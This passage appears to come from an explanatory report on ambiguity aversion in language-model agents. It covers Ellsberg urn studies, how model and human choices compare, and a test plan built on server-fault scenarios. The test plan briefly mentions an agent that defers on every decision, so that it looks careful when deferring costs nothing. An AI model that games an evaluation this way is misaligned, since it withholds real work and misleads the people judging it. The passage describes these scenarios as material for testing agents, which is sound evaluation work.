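When the analysis allowed for any theory with several priors that treats the two uncertain states alike, 68.2 per cent of people scored above 0.9. A rule that weights the best and worst cases explained the choices of 42.9 per cent of people better than any theory with a single probability function, while a single-probability theory did better for 44.8 per cent. The best-fitting weights suggest only mild ambiguity aversion on average.

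The small language models that nearly always chose the known urn look far more extreme. Part of that difference may come from the method, since people can show a slight preference when they divide a budget, but the models had to pick one of two urns. Researchers could settle this by giving language models the same budgets to divide.

### Interpreting the results

A language model that chooses the known urn may be repeating something from its training data. Ellsberg's urn appears in many textbooks, usually with the observation that people prefer known odds. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave older models, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, classic questions from psychology. Larger and more advanced models answered questions about preferences in a more human-like way, which was less consistent with expected utility, but they answered questions about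 beliefs more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten belief questions right, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 model got five. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made the preferences more human-like, though they didn't test this.

Even real ambiguity aversion needn't be a defect. If the person offering the bet also filled the unknown urn, it's sensible to suspect they put in few balls of the winning colour. The prompt in *Sparks of Rationality* gave no information about who had filled it. A server agent that prefers a rollback with a known result may also be doing what its owner wants. But if a random process filled the urn and the unknown bet pays more, an agent that refuses it for both colours gives up money for no benefit.

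Another limitation is that the newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The evidence on urns comes mostly from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Since the results varied so much with size, reasoning and prompt, they are a poor basis for predicting what a model from late 2026 will do. Designers should rerun the tests on the exact model and system prompt they plan to deploy.

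### A short test plan

Before testing, the designer should fix the utilities and write down what the chosen standard requires in each case. The agent should state its credences in a separate session so its decisions don't influence them. A choice rate based on 100 independent trials has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, or about 3 with 1,000 trials. Spreading the trials over many wordings is better than repeating one prompt.

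A test designer can present the same problem as an urn and as a server fault, give the probabilities in numbers and in words, and reverse the order of the options. Each version should explain how the unknown quantity came about. If the agent avoids unknown odds only when the prompt mentions an urn, it may be repeating what textbooks say about urn problems. The other results are weak evidence of how the agent handles uncertainty if its choice changes with the order of the options.

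**The test should charge the agent for deferring.** If deferring is free, an agent can look careful by deferring every time. Suppose an engineer who knows the fault will repair the server for a fee of 52, which leaves 48. An SEU agent with credence 0.5 in model 1 should apply a fix, which is worth 50. A maxmin agent whose credences range from 0.3 to 0.7 and who can't toss a coin should call the engineer, because its best alternative is the rollback at 45. The designer can raise the fee in small steps to find the point at which the agent stops calling the engineer. Credal language models can be tested similarly, by charging them for each question on which they don't commit to an answer.

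The designer can offer the agent the $31 bet on the unknown urn against the $30 bet on the known one, once with red winning and once with black. An agent that picks the known urn both times isn't following SEU, though it may be following maxmin correctly. The designer can then offer Elga's two bets, one after the other, to see whether the agent passes up a sure gain, which few designers would want under any standard.

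Another test is to change the environment after training. Suppose the agent trains on servers where models 1 and 2 are each right half the time, so either fix is worth 50 on average and the rollback 45. The designer then adds power failures, so that each of the three faults accounts for a third of the jobs. If neither fix works on a power failure but the rollback is still worth 45, each fix is now worth only about 33. As failed repairs mount up, a good agent should lower its credence in both models and start rolling back or calling the engineer. An agent that keeps stating a credence of 0.5 and applying a fix would still score high on consistency with SEU, but it would average about 12 less per job than if it rolled back.
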